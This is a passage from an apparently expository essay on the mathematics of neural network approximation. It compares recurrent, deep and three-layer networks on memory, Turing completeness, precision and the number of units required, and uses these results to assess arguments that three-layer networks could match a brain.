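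Bishop extends the idea to systems with random inputs, which may be unbounded. The random steps must have the same statistics at all times and must shrink differences on average over time, though individual steps needn't. In Bishop's example, a coin toss chooses between two rules, each of which stretches one direction by a factor of 10/9 and halves the other. Either rule can increase the distance between two points, but over two steps the average distance falls by at least a tenth.

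By the theorem, the average error then stays below any chosen limit for all time, provided the network receives the same random inputs as the system. Bishop also tested this on a random rule whose points trace the shape of a fern. After training on sequences of 50 steps, a network with six hidden ReLU units did not build up error over test sequences of 10,000 steps. In related work, Bishop and Edwin Bonilla study networks that estimate a hidden signal from noisy measurements.

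### Systems that keep a memory

Ságodi and Park object that these conditions exclude much of what brains do. A system that forgets every starting state cannot sustain the activity needed to hold something in mind after it has disappeared, settle on one of several possible outcomes when making a decision, or keep up a repeating rhythm like those that control walking.

Ságodi and Park prove theorems that hold for all time and cover systems that can settle into different states depending on where they start. Their approximating networks are neural ODEs, continuous-time networks in which a feedforward network computes the rate of change from the current state. One of their examples is $ds/dt=s-s^3$, which settles at 1 from any positive start and at −1 from any negative start, so its final state preserves the sign of its starting state. If an approximation puts the boundary at 0.01 instead of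 0, it sends every starting state between 0 and 0.01 to the wrong end, and the error stays at about 2 forever. For starting states between −2 and 2, this affects 0.25% of them. Ságodi and Park therefore require the network to stay within $\varepsilon$ of the true system for all time, except from a fraction of starting states smaller than a chosen $\delta$.

Rhythms are harder to approximate, because a network whose cycle is 0.1% too long is half a cycle behind after 500 cycles. In their proof, Ságodi and Park correct the period exactly, but almost any later change to the weights would make it wrong again. They doubt that ordinary training could achieve the guarantee for rhythms.

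Some memories need a continuous range of values, such as the direction an animal is facing. A slightly wrong rule typically breaks the range into separate points, so the network remembers a rounded value. The theorem allows this as long as the points are close enough together.

These theorems don't cover systems with inputs, and Ságodi and Park describe that case as open.

### Which conditions a brain meets

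A brain probably meets the conditions of the basic theorem. Its cells have a maximum firing rate, so its activity stays in a bounded region, and its lifetime is finite. Learning changes the strengths of its connections, but we can include those strengths in the state. That makes the state enormous, but it is still a finite list of numbers in any reasonable model. We can treat noise as another input.

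*Layered Dissipative Neural Fields* (2026) proves a finite-time theorem for models that treat the cortex as a continuous sheet with infinitely many neurons. The theorem shows that networks of this kind can approximate a broad class of similar equations, but it doesn't show that they resemble a real cortex.

The error bound makes the finite-time guarantee almost useless for a brain. Suppose small differences in the brain's activity could grow by a factor of $e$ each second. Keeping the bound at 0.01 for one minute would then require the network to match the rule governing that activity to within about $10^{-28}$. A brain may amplify differences less than this, but we would need to know how it treats them to establish a better guarantee, and the theorem doesn't provide that information.

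The all-time theorems avoid this problem, but their conditions fit only parts of a brain. Fading memory is plausible for the early stages of vision, where a response depends mostly on what the eye has just seen, but not for a whole person, who can act on something heard once, decades ago. Hanson's stability condition would require any two starting states of a brain to converge under the same inputs, so that past experience made no lasting difference. Bishop's theorem needs statistics that don't change, but brains grow, learn and age. Ságodi and Park's theorem allows lasting memories, but it doesn't cover a system that receives inputs all the time, as a brain does.

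A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that intelligence doesn't depend on following one exact trajectory, since nerve cells rarely respond in exactly the same way twice and people remain intelligent regardless. A proof would then have to show that the network keeps the right memories and responds appropriately to new events, even while its detailed activity diverges from the brain's. Closeness over a limited time doesn't guarantee this. Ságodi and Park point out that a model can have a low average error and still get the long-run behaviour wrong, for instance when a stored memory drifts.

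## Where the two designs are equivalent and where they are not

Premise 3 is that three-layer networks and recurrent networks are equivalent. Deriving it from the first two premises proves little, since the same reasoning would make polynomials equivalent to both. Unrolling a recurrent network into a feedforward one is a better argument, because the two match exactly.

### Unrolling step by step

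If a recurrent network starts from a state of zero, its first three states are

$$h[1]=f(Bx[1]+c),\qquad h[2]=f(Ah[1]+Bx[2]+c),\qquad h[3]=f(Ah[2]+Bx[3]+c)$$

Substituting each formula into the next gives the output at step 3:

$$y[3]=V f\big(A f(A f(Bx[1]+c)+Bx[2]+c)+Bx[3]+c\big)$$

This expression, read from the inside out, is the unrolled network with its three hidden layers. The substitution works for any activation function and any number of steps, as long as we choose the number beforehand.

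In this network, $x[2]$ and $x[3]$ enter at the second and third hidden layers. A standard feedforward network takes all its inputs at the first hidden layer, so its first two layers have to pass $x[3]$ on to the third. A single ReLU unit would turn a negative number into zero, but two units can carry any number, because $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. For −3, the two units output 0 and 3, and the difference is −3.

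Jiao and colleagues use this trick to prove that for any recurrent ReLU network of width $W$ and depth $L$, read out at step $t$, there is a feedforward network of width $(2t-1)W$ and depth $tL$ that gives the same output for every input sequence. Each layer of the feedforward network has $W$ units for the current step and $2W$ units for each of the other $t-1$ steps, to carry either an input not yet processed or a state that a later recurrent layer will use.

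For the two-unit network that tracks whether a stream has an odd number of 1s, four steps give a width of 14 and a depth of 4, or up to 56 units. But bits are never negative, so each bit still to be processed needs only one unit, and layers of 5, 4, 3 and 2 units are enough.

Jiao and colleagues describe the feedforward network as "slightly larger", but a recurrent network of width 10 and depth 1, run for 100 steps, becomes a feedforward network of width 1,990 and depth 100. The number of units grows from 10 to as many as 199,000. Only 1,000 of these (10 for each of the 100 steps) perform the original network's computations, and the rest pass numbers from layer to layer. Jiao and colleagues study how quickly a recurrent network's error falls as it gets more data. They keep the sequence length fixed, so the growth is a constant factor and doesn't affect that rate. "Slightly" is therefore reasonable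 for their purpose, but it is misleading in an argument about brains, which run for a very long time.

### From feedforward to recurrent

The conversion in the other direction is also exact, but it requires inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose a sequence has $N$ items of $d$ numbers each, and a feedforward network of width $W$ and depth $L$ reads the items up to some chosen step. Then a recurrent network of width $(d+1)W+1$ with $2L+2N$ stacked recurrent layers gives the same output at that step. A three-layer network with ten hidden units has depth 2, because depth counts the output layer but not the input layer. If the sequence consists of 100 single numbers, the matching recurrent network has width 21 and 204 layers.

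The recurrent network needs so many layers because a feedforward unit can have a different weight for every item, whereas a recurrent layer applies the same weights at every step. A recurrent layer that keeps a running total gives all past items equal weight. If another layer keeps a running total of those totals, the latest item has weight 1, the one before it 2, and the one before that 3. One more layer gives weights of 1, 3 and 6. Combinations of these patterns can produce any weights. For example, adding the first and third patterns and subtracting twice the second gives 0, 0 and 1, which picks out the oldest of three items. A sequence of $N$ items needs $N$ patterns, and therefore $N$ layers. Jiao and colleagues then double the number of layers, because the running totals require units without an activation function, and it takes two ReLU layers to reproduce one layer of those units.

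In *Equivalence Results between Feedforward and Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequences*, Sperduti gives a construction with a single recurrent layer that separates the function from the memory. Because the recurrent network receives one item at a time, rather than the whole sequence at once like the feedforward network, it needs additional units to keep a record of earlier items. For a weighted sum of the last 100 inputs, with one number per step, Sperduti's bound is 100 memory units, one per input. The bound can be lower if the sequences are few or repetitive, because the construction only has to work for a given finite set of them. The memory units are linear, but sigmoid-like units can replace them with as small an error as desired.

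### Getting down to three layers

An unrolled network has at least one hidden layer for every time step, so it is usually deep. This doesn't affect Wichmann and Geirhos's claim that no task strictly requires recurrence. But premise 3 is about three-layer networks, so it needs a second step. If the number of time steps is fixed and the inputs are bounded, the unrolled network computes a continuous function on a closed, bounded set. By the universal approximation theorem, a three-layer network can then approximate this function to within any chosen error. Unlike unrolling, this step is not exact, and the three-layer network can be enormously wide, as the next section explains.

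| From | To | Match | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Deep feedforward | Exact | Fixed length |
| Deep feedforward | Recurrent | Exact | Fixed length, inputs from 0 to 1 |
| Recurrent | Three-layer | Within any error above zero | Fixed length, bounded inputs |
| Three-layer, whole input at once | Recurrent, run for one step | Exact | None, since the loop weights can be zero |

### Inputs of any length

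For every length, some feedforward network matches a given recurrent network. It doesn't follow that one feedforward network matches it for every length.

Parity, the question of whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s, shows the difference. The two-unit recurrent network can compute parity for strings of any length. A feedforward network with 100 inputs can handle shorter strings if we set the unused inputs to 0, but it can't take longer ones.

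Sliding the feedforward network along the string so that it always receives the latest 100 bits doesn't help. Changing a bit that has already left the window changes the right answer but not the network's input, so the network is wrong about one of the two strings. All strings of a given length above 100 can be paired this way, so the network is wrong about exactly half of them, which is no better than guessing.

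Another option is an infinite list of feedforward networks, one for each input length. Merrill (2021), in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, mentions that infinite families of circuits can solve problems that no computer can. Suppose the network for strings of length $n$ ignores its input and outputs 1 if the $n$th computer program eventually stops, and 0 if it runs forever. Each network is trivial, but no program could write out the list, because no program can determine, for every program, whether it stops. A list for parity is easy to write out because each network extends the last one in the same way, but the rule for extending them then takes the place of the loop.

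A recurrent network can compute a great deal even if only its output feeds back. This feedback is enough for parity, because the network only has to remember its previous answer. *Computational Capabilities of Recurrent NARX Neural Networks* (Siegelmann, Horne and Giles, 1997) proves that, with suitable activation functions, a network of this kind with one hidden layer can simulate any fully connected recurrent network of $N$ units, taking $N+1$ steps for each original step. It can do this because its output can carry extra information between answers. If the output can only be 0 or 1 and the network must answer at every step, some tasks become impossible. For example, the paper's Dual Parity machine can receive 1s and output 0s forever while in either of two internal states, so no record of past inputs and outputs, however long, is enough to tell which state it is in.

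### When a limited window is enough

Recurrent networks with fading memory do have a feedforward replacement that works for any length. In *Stable Recurrent Models*, John Miller and Moritz Hardt calculate how many recent inputs it needs. They call a recurrent network stable if there is a number $\lambda$ below 1 such that, whenever two different states receive the same input, the distance between them shrinks to at most $\lambda$ times what it was. Suppose a single input can change the state by at most 1. A copy of the network that starts from zero and reads only the last $k$ inputs then has a state within $\varepsilon$ of the original's if

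$$k\ge\frac{\log\big(1/((1-\lambda)\varepsilon)\big)}{\log(1/\lambda)}$$

For an error of 0.01, the window is 66 steps when $\lambda=0.9$ and 917 steps when $\lambda=0.99$. Unrolling the copy over its window gives a feedforward network, and the same window works for sequences of any length.

The parity network isn't stable, because its answer depends on every bit it has received. Miller and Hardt point out that any recurrent network without a feedforward approximation must be unstable in this sense. *Feed-forward approximations to dynamic recurrent network architectures* (2017) similarly reports that its own feedforward substitutes become inaccurate when the recurrent network oscillates or is unstable.

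Miller and Hardt also prove that if a stable network and its limited-window copy start from the same weights, and the training steps shrink quickly enough, the two make nearly the same predictions after training.

To test how stability affects performance, the researchers trained a simple recurrent network and an LSTM (long short-term memory) on four tasks, then trained them again with the weights constrained to keep the networks stable. An LSTM has extra units that control what its state keeps.

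| Task and measure | Simple network, unconstrained | Simple network, stable | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting music (lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling words in travel requests (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting words (lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting characters (lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

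Constraining the networks to be stable barely affected the simple ones but made the LSTMs clearly worse at predicting text. Miller and Hardt think stability itself hurts performance less than this result suggests, because the unconstrained LSTMs also behaved stably on real text when measured over 80 to 100 steps at a time. They conjecture that feedforward networks can approximate all recurrent networks trained in practice.

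The experiments used networks with a single recurrent layer. Miller and Hardt note that the similar scores could mean either that the tasks don't require long-term memory or that the unstable networks hadn't acquired any. In either case, the scores don't show that a limited window is enough for a task that does require long-term memory. Miller and Hardt also decline to call recurrent networks unnecessary, partly because the feedforward version has $k$ times as many weights.

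### Turing machines and precision

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite set of rules and a tape of unlimited length, on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992) that recurrent networks whose weights are fractions can simulate every Turing machine. A network of about 1,000 units can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The number of steps the network takes is at most a constant multiple of the number the Turing machine takes.

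A fixed number of units can hold a tape of any length because a unit's output is a number, and a number can have any number of digits. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2025), in *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks*, describe the usual code, which writes each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3, in base 4. The bits 1, 0, 1 become

$$s=\frac34+\frac1{16}+\frac3{64}=0.859375$$

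If the first bit is 0, $s$ lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and if it is 1, $s$ lies between 3/4 and 1. The formula $\mathrm{ReLU}(4s-2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(4s-3)$ gives 0 in the lower range and 1 in the upper one, so two units can read the bit. The gap between the ranges is needed because a ReLU network's output is continuous and can't jump from 0 to 1. To remove the first bit, the network multiplies $s$ by 4 and subtracts the first digit. For example, $4\times0.859375-3=0.4375$, which is the code for 0, 1. To add a bit, it adds the new digit to $s$ and divides by 4. Two such numbers can store the whole tape, one for each side of the position the machine is reading.

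The encoding requires unlimited precision. Each bit on the tape takes two binary digits, and the numbers in ordinary computers have 53, so each number can hold about 26 bits of tape. Errors also grow fourfold each time the network removes a bit, so an error of one in a million grows to about 1 after ten removals. Merrill adds that the simulation may run for any number of steps before it answers, whereas recurrent networks in practice take one step per input.

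Without these two freedoms, recurrent networks are much weaker. According to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), recurrent networks of threshold units with finite precision and a fixed number of operations per symbol can recognise only regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. Parity is regular, but the set of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's is not, because recognising it requires counting without limit. The assumed precision largely determines what a recurrent network can compute. Merrill explains that if the weights can be any real numbers, with infinitely many digits, the network can even solve problems that no Turing machine can.

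The unlimited resource can be memory instead of precision. *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* calls unlimited precision biologically implausible and replaces it with a memory that adds units as the Turing machine's tape grows, with no maximum size. A network of 54 units with this memory can simulate a universal Turing machine.

The two designs differ even when the recurrent network has finitely many states. A recurrent network with ten 32-bit units has at most $2^{320}$ states, or about $10^{96}$. It can't count forever, but it can compute parity for strings of any length. Siegelmann and colleagues cite Marvin Minsky's result that every machine with finitely many states can be built as a recurrent network of threshold units. A feedforward network with ordinary activation functions always finishes after a fixed number of layers, so it can't run a computation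 of unlimited length. The claim in the forum exchange that networks with four hidden layers are Turing complete is therefore false.

### One recurrent network for every function

The Turing machine simulations require an input already in the base-4 code. Bournez and colleagues remove this condition and so obtain a new kind of universal approximation theorem. For functions that take a number from 0 to 1 and return another, there is a single ReLU network with fixed weights and at most 12 units in any layer. Its three inputs are a number $x$, the target function $g$ coded as another number, and the allowed error $\varepsilon$. The network's output goes back in as its next input $T$ times, after which one of its outputs is within $\varepsilon$ of $g(x)$. $T$ depends on $g$ and $\varepsilon$ but not on $x$.

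This version covers functions made of straight pieces with rational coefficients. Another version covers every continuous function, but the description may then need infinitely many digits.

The difficult step is converting an ordinary number into the code. The first binary digit of $x$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $x = 1/2$, and a ReLU network can't switch so abruptly, so any converter fails for a few values of $x$. Bournez and colleagues run one converter on $x$ and another on a slightly shifted $x$, so at least one always succeeds, and they include a signal that marks a possible failure.

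A more complicated function usually takes a wider network in the three-layer theorem, but in the recurrent theorem it takes a longer description and more repetitions of the same fixed network. No single ReLU feedforward network can do this, even if it receives the description too. For any one description, its output has a limited number of straight pieces, so it can't follow a large zigzag with many more. But the recurrent network doesn't find the function either, because someone has to supply the description.

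### An objection from language

In 1989 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman concluded from Hornik and colleagues' theorem that feedforward networks "are effectively Turing machines". Levelt (1990), in *Are multilayer feedforward networks effectively Turing Machines?*, replied that the theorem does not establish this. The version at issue allows large errors on inputs with a small total probability, and language has infinitely many possible sentences.

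One of Levelt's examples is a tiny language with the words "John", "Peter", "went" and "and". Its sentences include "John went", "John and Peter went" and longer ones of the same form. Levelt lists all strings of these words, shortest first, and gives them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. The first 84 strings have at most three words, and only two of them, "John went" and "Peter went", are sentences. A network that classifies these 84 correctly has a total error of at most $2^{-84}$, or about $5\times10^{-26}$, even if it is wrong about every longer string. The theorem's measure would rate such a network as an excellent approximation, even though it would reject "John and Peter went" and accept longer strings that are not sentences.

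The theorem wouldn't apply to a fairer measure that counted every level of complexity equally, because the weights would add up to infinity. Levelt is right that the theorem doesn't give feedforward networks an unlimited rule. The objection is weaker against recurrent networks, because the tiny language is regular and a small recurrent network can recognise its sentences at any length. However, no recurrent network with finite precision can handle unlimited nesting of clauses inside clauses.

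### Finite lives

A defender of premise 3 can reply that no brain has to handle unlimited inputs. People lose track after a few levels of nesting and hear a finite number of sentences in a lifetime. Levelt accepts that feedforward networks can approximate such rules in a "trivial sense", by producing the correct output for a finite set of cases.

The reply is correct, but the feedforward network would have to be very large. An 80-year life lasts about $2.5\times10^{12}$ milliseconds. If a recurrent network that updates every millisecond could do everything a brain does, some feedforward network could do the same for that whole life. By Jiao and colleagues' formula, it would have 2.5 trillion times as many layers as the recurrent network, each about 5 trillion times as wide.

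But the same reply makes a lookup table equivalent to a brain, so it has the same weakness as the argument that covers polynomials. If a life contains a finite number of distinguishable inputs, a finite table can list the right response to every possible history. Even for 100-bit strings, the table has about $1.3\times10^{30}$ rows.

The reply also leaves out how people cope with longer inputs. Someone who can tell whether ten coin tosses included an odd number of heads can do the same for eleven or a hundred without growing new brain cells for each extra toss. The recurrent network does this by using the same weights at every step. A feedforward network with 100 inputs can give the same answers for up to 100 tosses, but it has separate weights for each toss, and nothing in its design makes the weights for the 58th toss consistent with those for the 57th.

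## How many units and steps each network needs

Two families of networks can have the same expressive power even if one needs a million times as many units to compute the same function. Universal approximation theorems don't show this difference, because they allow any number of units. Other theorems limit the number of units needed, and those limits depend mostly on how many inputs the function has, how smooth it is, and whether it can be built by repeating a simpler function.

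### The curse of dimensionality

The bump network described earlier approximates a function of one input to within 0.01 by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into 50 cells. With two inputs there are 2,500 square cells, with three there are 125,000 cells, and with ten there are $50^{10}$, or about $10^{17}$. The error also grows, because a corner of a ten-dimensional cell is about 0.03 from its middle instead of 0.01. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and would need about $10^{1332}$ cells. Mathematicians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

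Better constructions need fewer units, but none can keep the number small for every function. Gühring and colleagues review the results for functions of $d$ inputs whose derivatives up to order $n$ stay within a fixed bound. A three-layer network can approximate any of these functions to within $\varepsilon$ if its width grows like $\varepsilon^{-d/n}$. For some of them, the width has to grow at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)/n}$, whichever continuous activation function the network uses. With ten inputs and a bound on only the first derivatives, reducing the error by a factor of ten multiplies the minimum width by about a billion. If the first nine derivatives are all bounded, the factor is only ten.

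Adding layers doesn't solve this either. The number of weights a ReLU network design needs to approximate every function of this kind grows at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{-d/2n}$, however many layers it has. In the example with first derivatives only, this lower bound still grows by a factor of 100,000 for each tenfold reduction in error.

So "every continuous function" includes many functions that no network of feasible size could approximate, and presumably no brain could either. The argument about brains depends on how large a network must be to approximate the functions that an intelligent system actually has to compute.

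### Barron's exception

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found a large class of functions for which the error shrinks at the same rate whatever the number of inputs. The definition uses the fact that a function can usually be written as a sum of waves, each with a direction, a frequency and an amplitude. Multiply the amplitude of each wave by its frequency and add up the results:

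$$C=\int |\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega$$

Here $\omega$ gives the direction and frequency of a wave, and $|\hat f(\omega)|$ gives its amplitude. If $C$ is finite, some three-layer network with $N$ sigmoid units has an average squared error of at most a constant times $C^2/N$ on a bounded region. The typical error is the square root of this, so it shrinks like $C/\sqrt N$. A hundred times as many units reduce it tenfold, regardless of the number of inputs.

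*Mathematical theory of deep learning* explains that every function in Barron's class is, in the limit, an average of simple step-shaped functions, possibly infinitely many, each of which a single unit can produce. The proof then picks $N$ of these functions at random and averages them, a step that *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) traces to a technique of the mathematician Bernard Maurey. The error depends on $N$ and not on the number of inputs, much as the error of an opinion poll depends on how many people take part and hardly at all on the size of the country. At least one selection must do as well as the typical one, so a network with this error exists.

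The number of inputs can still matter because $C$ can depend on it. For the bell-shaped function $\exp(-|x|^2/2)$ of $d$ inputs, $C$ is about $\sqrt d$, so on a region of fixed size the required number of units grows only in proportion to $d$. Other functions have a much larger $C$. If the curve $\sin x+\tfrac13\sin 3x$ is rescaled to stay between −1 and 1, the product of 100 copies, each with its own input, also stays in that range, but its $C$ is above $10^{16}$, which makes the guarantee useless. Barron's bound also limits only the average error, so a network could be badly wrong on a small part of the region.

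The result depends on fitting the weights inside the hidden units to the target. Barron compares these networks with sums of $N$ terms fixed in advance, such as all polynomial terms up to some degree, where only the output weights can change. For the worst functions in the class, the typical error of such a sum shrinks no faster than $N^{-1/d}$. With ten inputs, reducing the error tenfold then takes ten billion times as many terms, while the network needs a hundred times as many units. Polynomials and three-layer networks are both universal, but for some functions a network needs far fewer units than a polynomial needs terms.

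### A sawtooth from two units

Recurrent networks can be more economical than three-layer ones in a similar way, and a function of a single input is enough to show it. The tent map rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1/2, and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 1/2 to 1. It takes two ReLU units:

$$T(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$$

This is the exclusive-or network from the first section with its input rescaled. Applying the tent map to its own output gives a curve with two teeth, because $T(x)$ covers the range from 0 to 1 twice, once rising and once falling. A third application gives four teeth. Each application doubles the number of straight pieces, so after $k$ applications there are $2^k$.

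A recurrent network can do this with the same two units at every step. It receives $x$ at the first step and 0 afterwards, and its weights are

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&-4\\2&-4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad c=\begin{pmatrix}0\\-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{pmatrix}2&-4\end{pmatrix}$$

A three-layer ReLU network has to produce all the straight pieces of its output at once. Each hidden unit bends the output at one point at most, so $N$ units give at most $N+1$ pieces.

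| Times the tent map is applied | Straight pieces | Units in the recurrent network | Units in the unrolled network | Minimum units in a three-layer ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 | 10 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 | 20 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 | 40 | 1,048,575 |

Most of the reduction in units comes from depth, since an ordinary feedforward network with 20 hidden layers needs only 40 units. The recurrent network needs only 2 because it uses the same units 20 times.

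The last column is for computing the sawtooth exactly, which is more than universal approximation requires. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) shows that even a rough match takes nearly as many units. Take $2^{20}$ evenly spaced points, starting at 0, and label them 0 and 1 alternately. The sawtooth gives the right label at every point. A curve with few straight pieces can't go up and down often enough to do the same. If it has $p$ pieces, it gets at least a fraction $(n-4p)/(3n)$ of $n$ such points wrong. By this formula, a three-layer ReLU network with 100,000 units gets at least a fifth of the labels wrong.

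Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, extends this to networks with several layers. For every whole number $k$, there is a function with these two properties:

- A ReLU network with $2k^3+8$ layers and $3k^3+12$ units computes it exactly.
- Every ReLU network with at most $k$ layers and at most $2^k$ units has an average error of at least 1/64.

For $k=20$, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, and no network with 20 layers and a million units comes close to matching it. The proof again counts how often the output goes up and down. Adding two curves made of straight pieces gives at most the sum of their numbers of pieces, but feeding one curve into the other can multiply those numbers. If the function has one input, the deep network reuses only five distinct weights and biases. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise attributes the deep network's small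 size to the reuse of one module.

Few functions have such a shortcut. Telgarsky's theorem for randomly labelled points applies to the two-unit recurrent design above, which has ten weights and biases. If the design runs for 20 steps on about 430,000 such points, then with 99% probability every choice of the ten numbers gets at least a quarter of the labels wrong. The same design labels more than a million points perfectly when the labels alternate.

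The sawtooth is also an unusual function to want to compute. After 20 applications its slope is about a million, so changing the input by one part in a million can change the output from 0 to 1. Signals in a brain are nowhere near that precise. The example proves that a recurrent network can be hundreds of thousands of times smaller than any three-layer ReLU network that computes the same function, but it doesn't prove that this is true for recognising a face.

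### One extra layer

Functions with many inputs can separate the two designs without such extreme slopes. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, compare networks with one and two hidden layers, which they call 2-layer and 3-layer networks. For every large enough number of inputs $d$, they prove that there are a function and a probability distribution over the inputs for which:

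- A network with two hidden layers, whose width is a constant times $d^{4.75}$, computes the function.
- Every network with one hidden layer has an average squared error above some fixed constant, unless its width grows exponentially with $d$.

This holds for practically every activation function in use and for weights of any size in the network with one hidden layer.

The function's value depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can approximate it easily. The first layer squares each coordinate of the input, the sum of the squares is the squared distance, and the second layer then only has to approximate a function of one variable.

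In a network with one hidden layer, each unit responds to a single weighted sum of the inputs, so its output varies in one direction and is constant in all directions at right angles to it. Its output is therefore made up only of waves that run along that direction, whereas a function of distance has waves running equally in every direction. Eldan and Shamir multiply the function computed by a network with $N$ units by a factor that accounts for the probability distribution, and show that the waves of the product fit inside $N$ narrow tubes through the origin. The share of possible directions that a few tubes cover shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions $d$ grows.

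*Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (2016) extends the result to a simpler task, which is to output 1 for points inside a certain ball and 0 for points outside. Eldan and Shamir's function is roughly a set of nested shells, each a large ball minus a smaller one. If narrow three-layer networks could approximate every such ball very accurately, adding and subtracting them would give a narrow three-layer network for the shells, which is impossible. So some of the balls need exponential width at high accuracy, while a network with two hidden layers can approximate them with a width that grows like $d^2$.

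These theorems give growth rates but not the constants, so they don't establish how wide a three-layer network must be for 100 inputs. The gap also depends on the required accuracy. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2019) proves that if the function of distance never has a slope above 1 and the allowed error $\varepsilon$ is fixed, the width of a three-layer network needs to grow only like a power of $d$. This guarantee is weak because the exponent in the proof grows like $\varepsilon^{-9}$, which is a billion for an error of 0.1.

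The type of unit can matter as much as the number of layers. The parity of $d$ bits takes about $d$ units in a three-layer network, as in the four-bit example in the first section. But if a circuit of *and*, *or* and *not* gates has a fixed number of layers, the number of gates it needs for parity grows faster than any power of $d$, a classical result that Eldan and Shamir cite.

### One network for every accuracy

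In the usual universal approximation theorem, we choose the allowed error first and then a network that meets it. *A Quantifier-Reversal Approximation Paradigm for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Hutter, Abadie and Bölcskei, 2025) reverses this order. For each function in a certain class, a single recurrent network can reach any error above zero if it runs for long enough. Long division works the same way, with one fixed rule that gives another digit at each step.

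Their basic example computes $x^2$ from sawtooths. Gühring and colleagues give the formula, which was already known from work on deep feedforward networks:

$$x^2 = x-\frac{T(x)}{4}-\frac{T(T(x))}{16}-\frac{T(T(T(x)))}{64}-\dots\qquad (0\le x\le1)$$

Each step of the network subtracts one more term. For $x=0.6$, where the right answer is 0.36, it goes as follows:

| Steps after the input arrives | Tent map applied that many times | Amount subtracted | Output | Error |
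|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.375 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.0125 | 0.3625 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.0016 | 0.3609 | 0.0009 |

The network has seven ReLU units. Two take in the input, one for positive values and one for negative, since $x$ and $-x$ have the same square. Two more compute the next sawtooth, and one keeps the running total. The last two hold a number that sets the scale of the next sawtooth and shrinks to a quarter of its size at each step. From the first step after the input, the error after $t$ steps is at most $4^{-t}/4$ for every $x$ from −1 to 1. After nine steps, it is below one millionth.

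Abadie and colleagues prove a lower limit that also applies to three-layer ReLU networks. Over an interval of length $\ell$, any straight line differs from $x^2$ by at least $\ell^2/8$ somewhere. For an error of at most one millionth, no straight piece can be longer than about 0.0028, so covering −1 to 1 takes at least 708 pieces and therefore at least 707 units.

| Error | Steps for the seven-unit recurrent network | Minimum units in a three-layer ReLU network |
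|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.0001 | 6 | 70 |
| 0.000001 | 9 | 707 |
| 0.000000000001 | 19 | 707,106 |

This comparison depends heavily on the choice of ReLU. The three sigmoid units shown earlier came within 0.002 of $x^2$, and three are enough for any error above zero if the weights can change. For an error of one in a million, however, the output weights have to be over a million. The network then gets an answer between 0 and 1 by subtracting numbers of nearly two million from each other, so it uses fewer units but needs much greater precision.

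A deep feedforward network is also nearly as good here as the recurrent one. Unrolling the seven-unit network for nine steps after the input gives ten hidden layers with 70 units in total. Hutter and colleagues acknowledge that earlier deep networks achieved the same relation between size and error. The recurrent version stores only one set of weights, and running it longer makes it more accurate.

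Hutter and colleagues combine squaring networks to compute other polynomials. Two of them side by side, with 14 units in all, can multiply two numbers, because a product can be written as a difference of two squares. Higher powers are harder because computing $x^4$ means squaring the output of another squaring network while that output is still improving. To handle this, they add a five-unit clock that signals whenever the step number is a power of two. At each signal, the second network restarts from the first network's latest output. The number of units grows in proportion to the degree of the polynomial, and the running time also increases. For $x^{16}$ on the interval from −1 to 1, the general theorem guarantees an error of at most one in a million after 224 steps.

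### Every continuous function of one input

In the theorem of Abadie and colleagues, which covers every continuous function on the interval from −1 to 1, the number of hidden units needed does not depend on the degree. Their recurrent network never needs more than 5,320.

The proof starts from a sequence of polynomials that approach the target function. One part of the network simulates a Turing machine, which reads the coefficients of these polynomials from its tape. The other part holds $x$ as an ordinary number and carries out the additions and multiplications that the machine selects. The network doesn't convert $x$ into digits, because that would require jumps that a ReLU network can't produce.

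The network stores the complexity of the function in the digits of its weights. The list of polynomials is usually infinite, so the tape code described earlier represents it as a number with infinitely many digits. A fixed size of 5,320 units is therefore enough only if the weights can have unlimited precision.

The general construction also takes more steps. For $x^2$, the theorem's error bound takes effect only after 5,400 steps, when it is well below one in a million. The seven-unit network designed for $x^2$ needs nine steps.

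A ReLU network of fixed size cannot reach every accuracy within a fixed number of steps, because its output can bend at only a limited number of points. Abadie and colleagues show that with $m$ hidden units, the output $t$ steps after the input bends at no more than $(m+1)^{t+1}-1$ points. A network with seven units therefore needs at least three steps after the input to come within one in a million of $x^2$.

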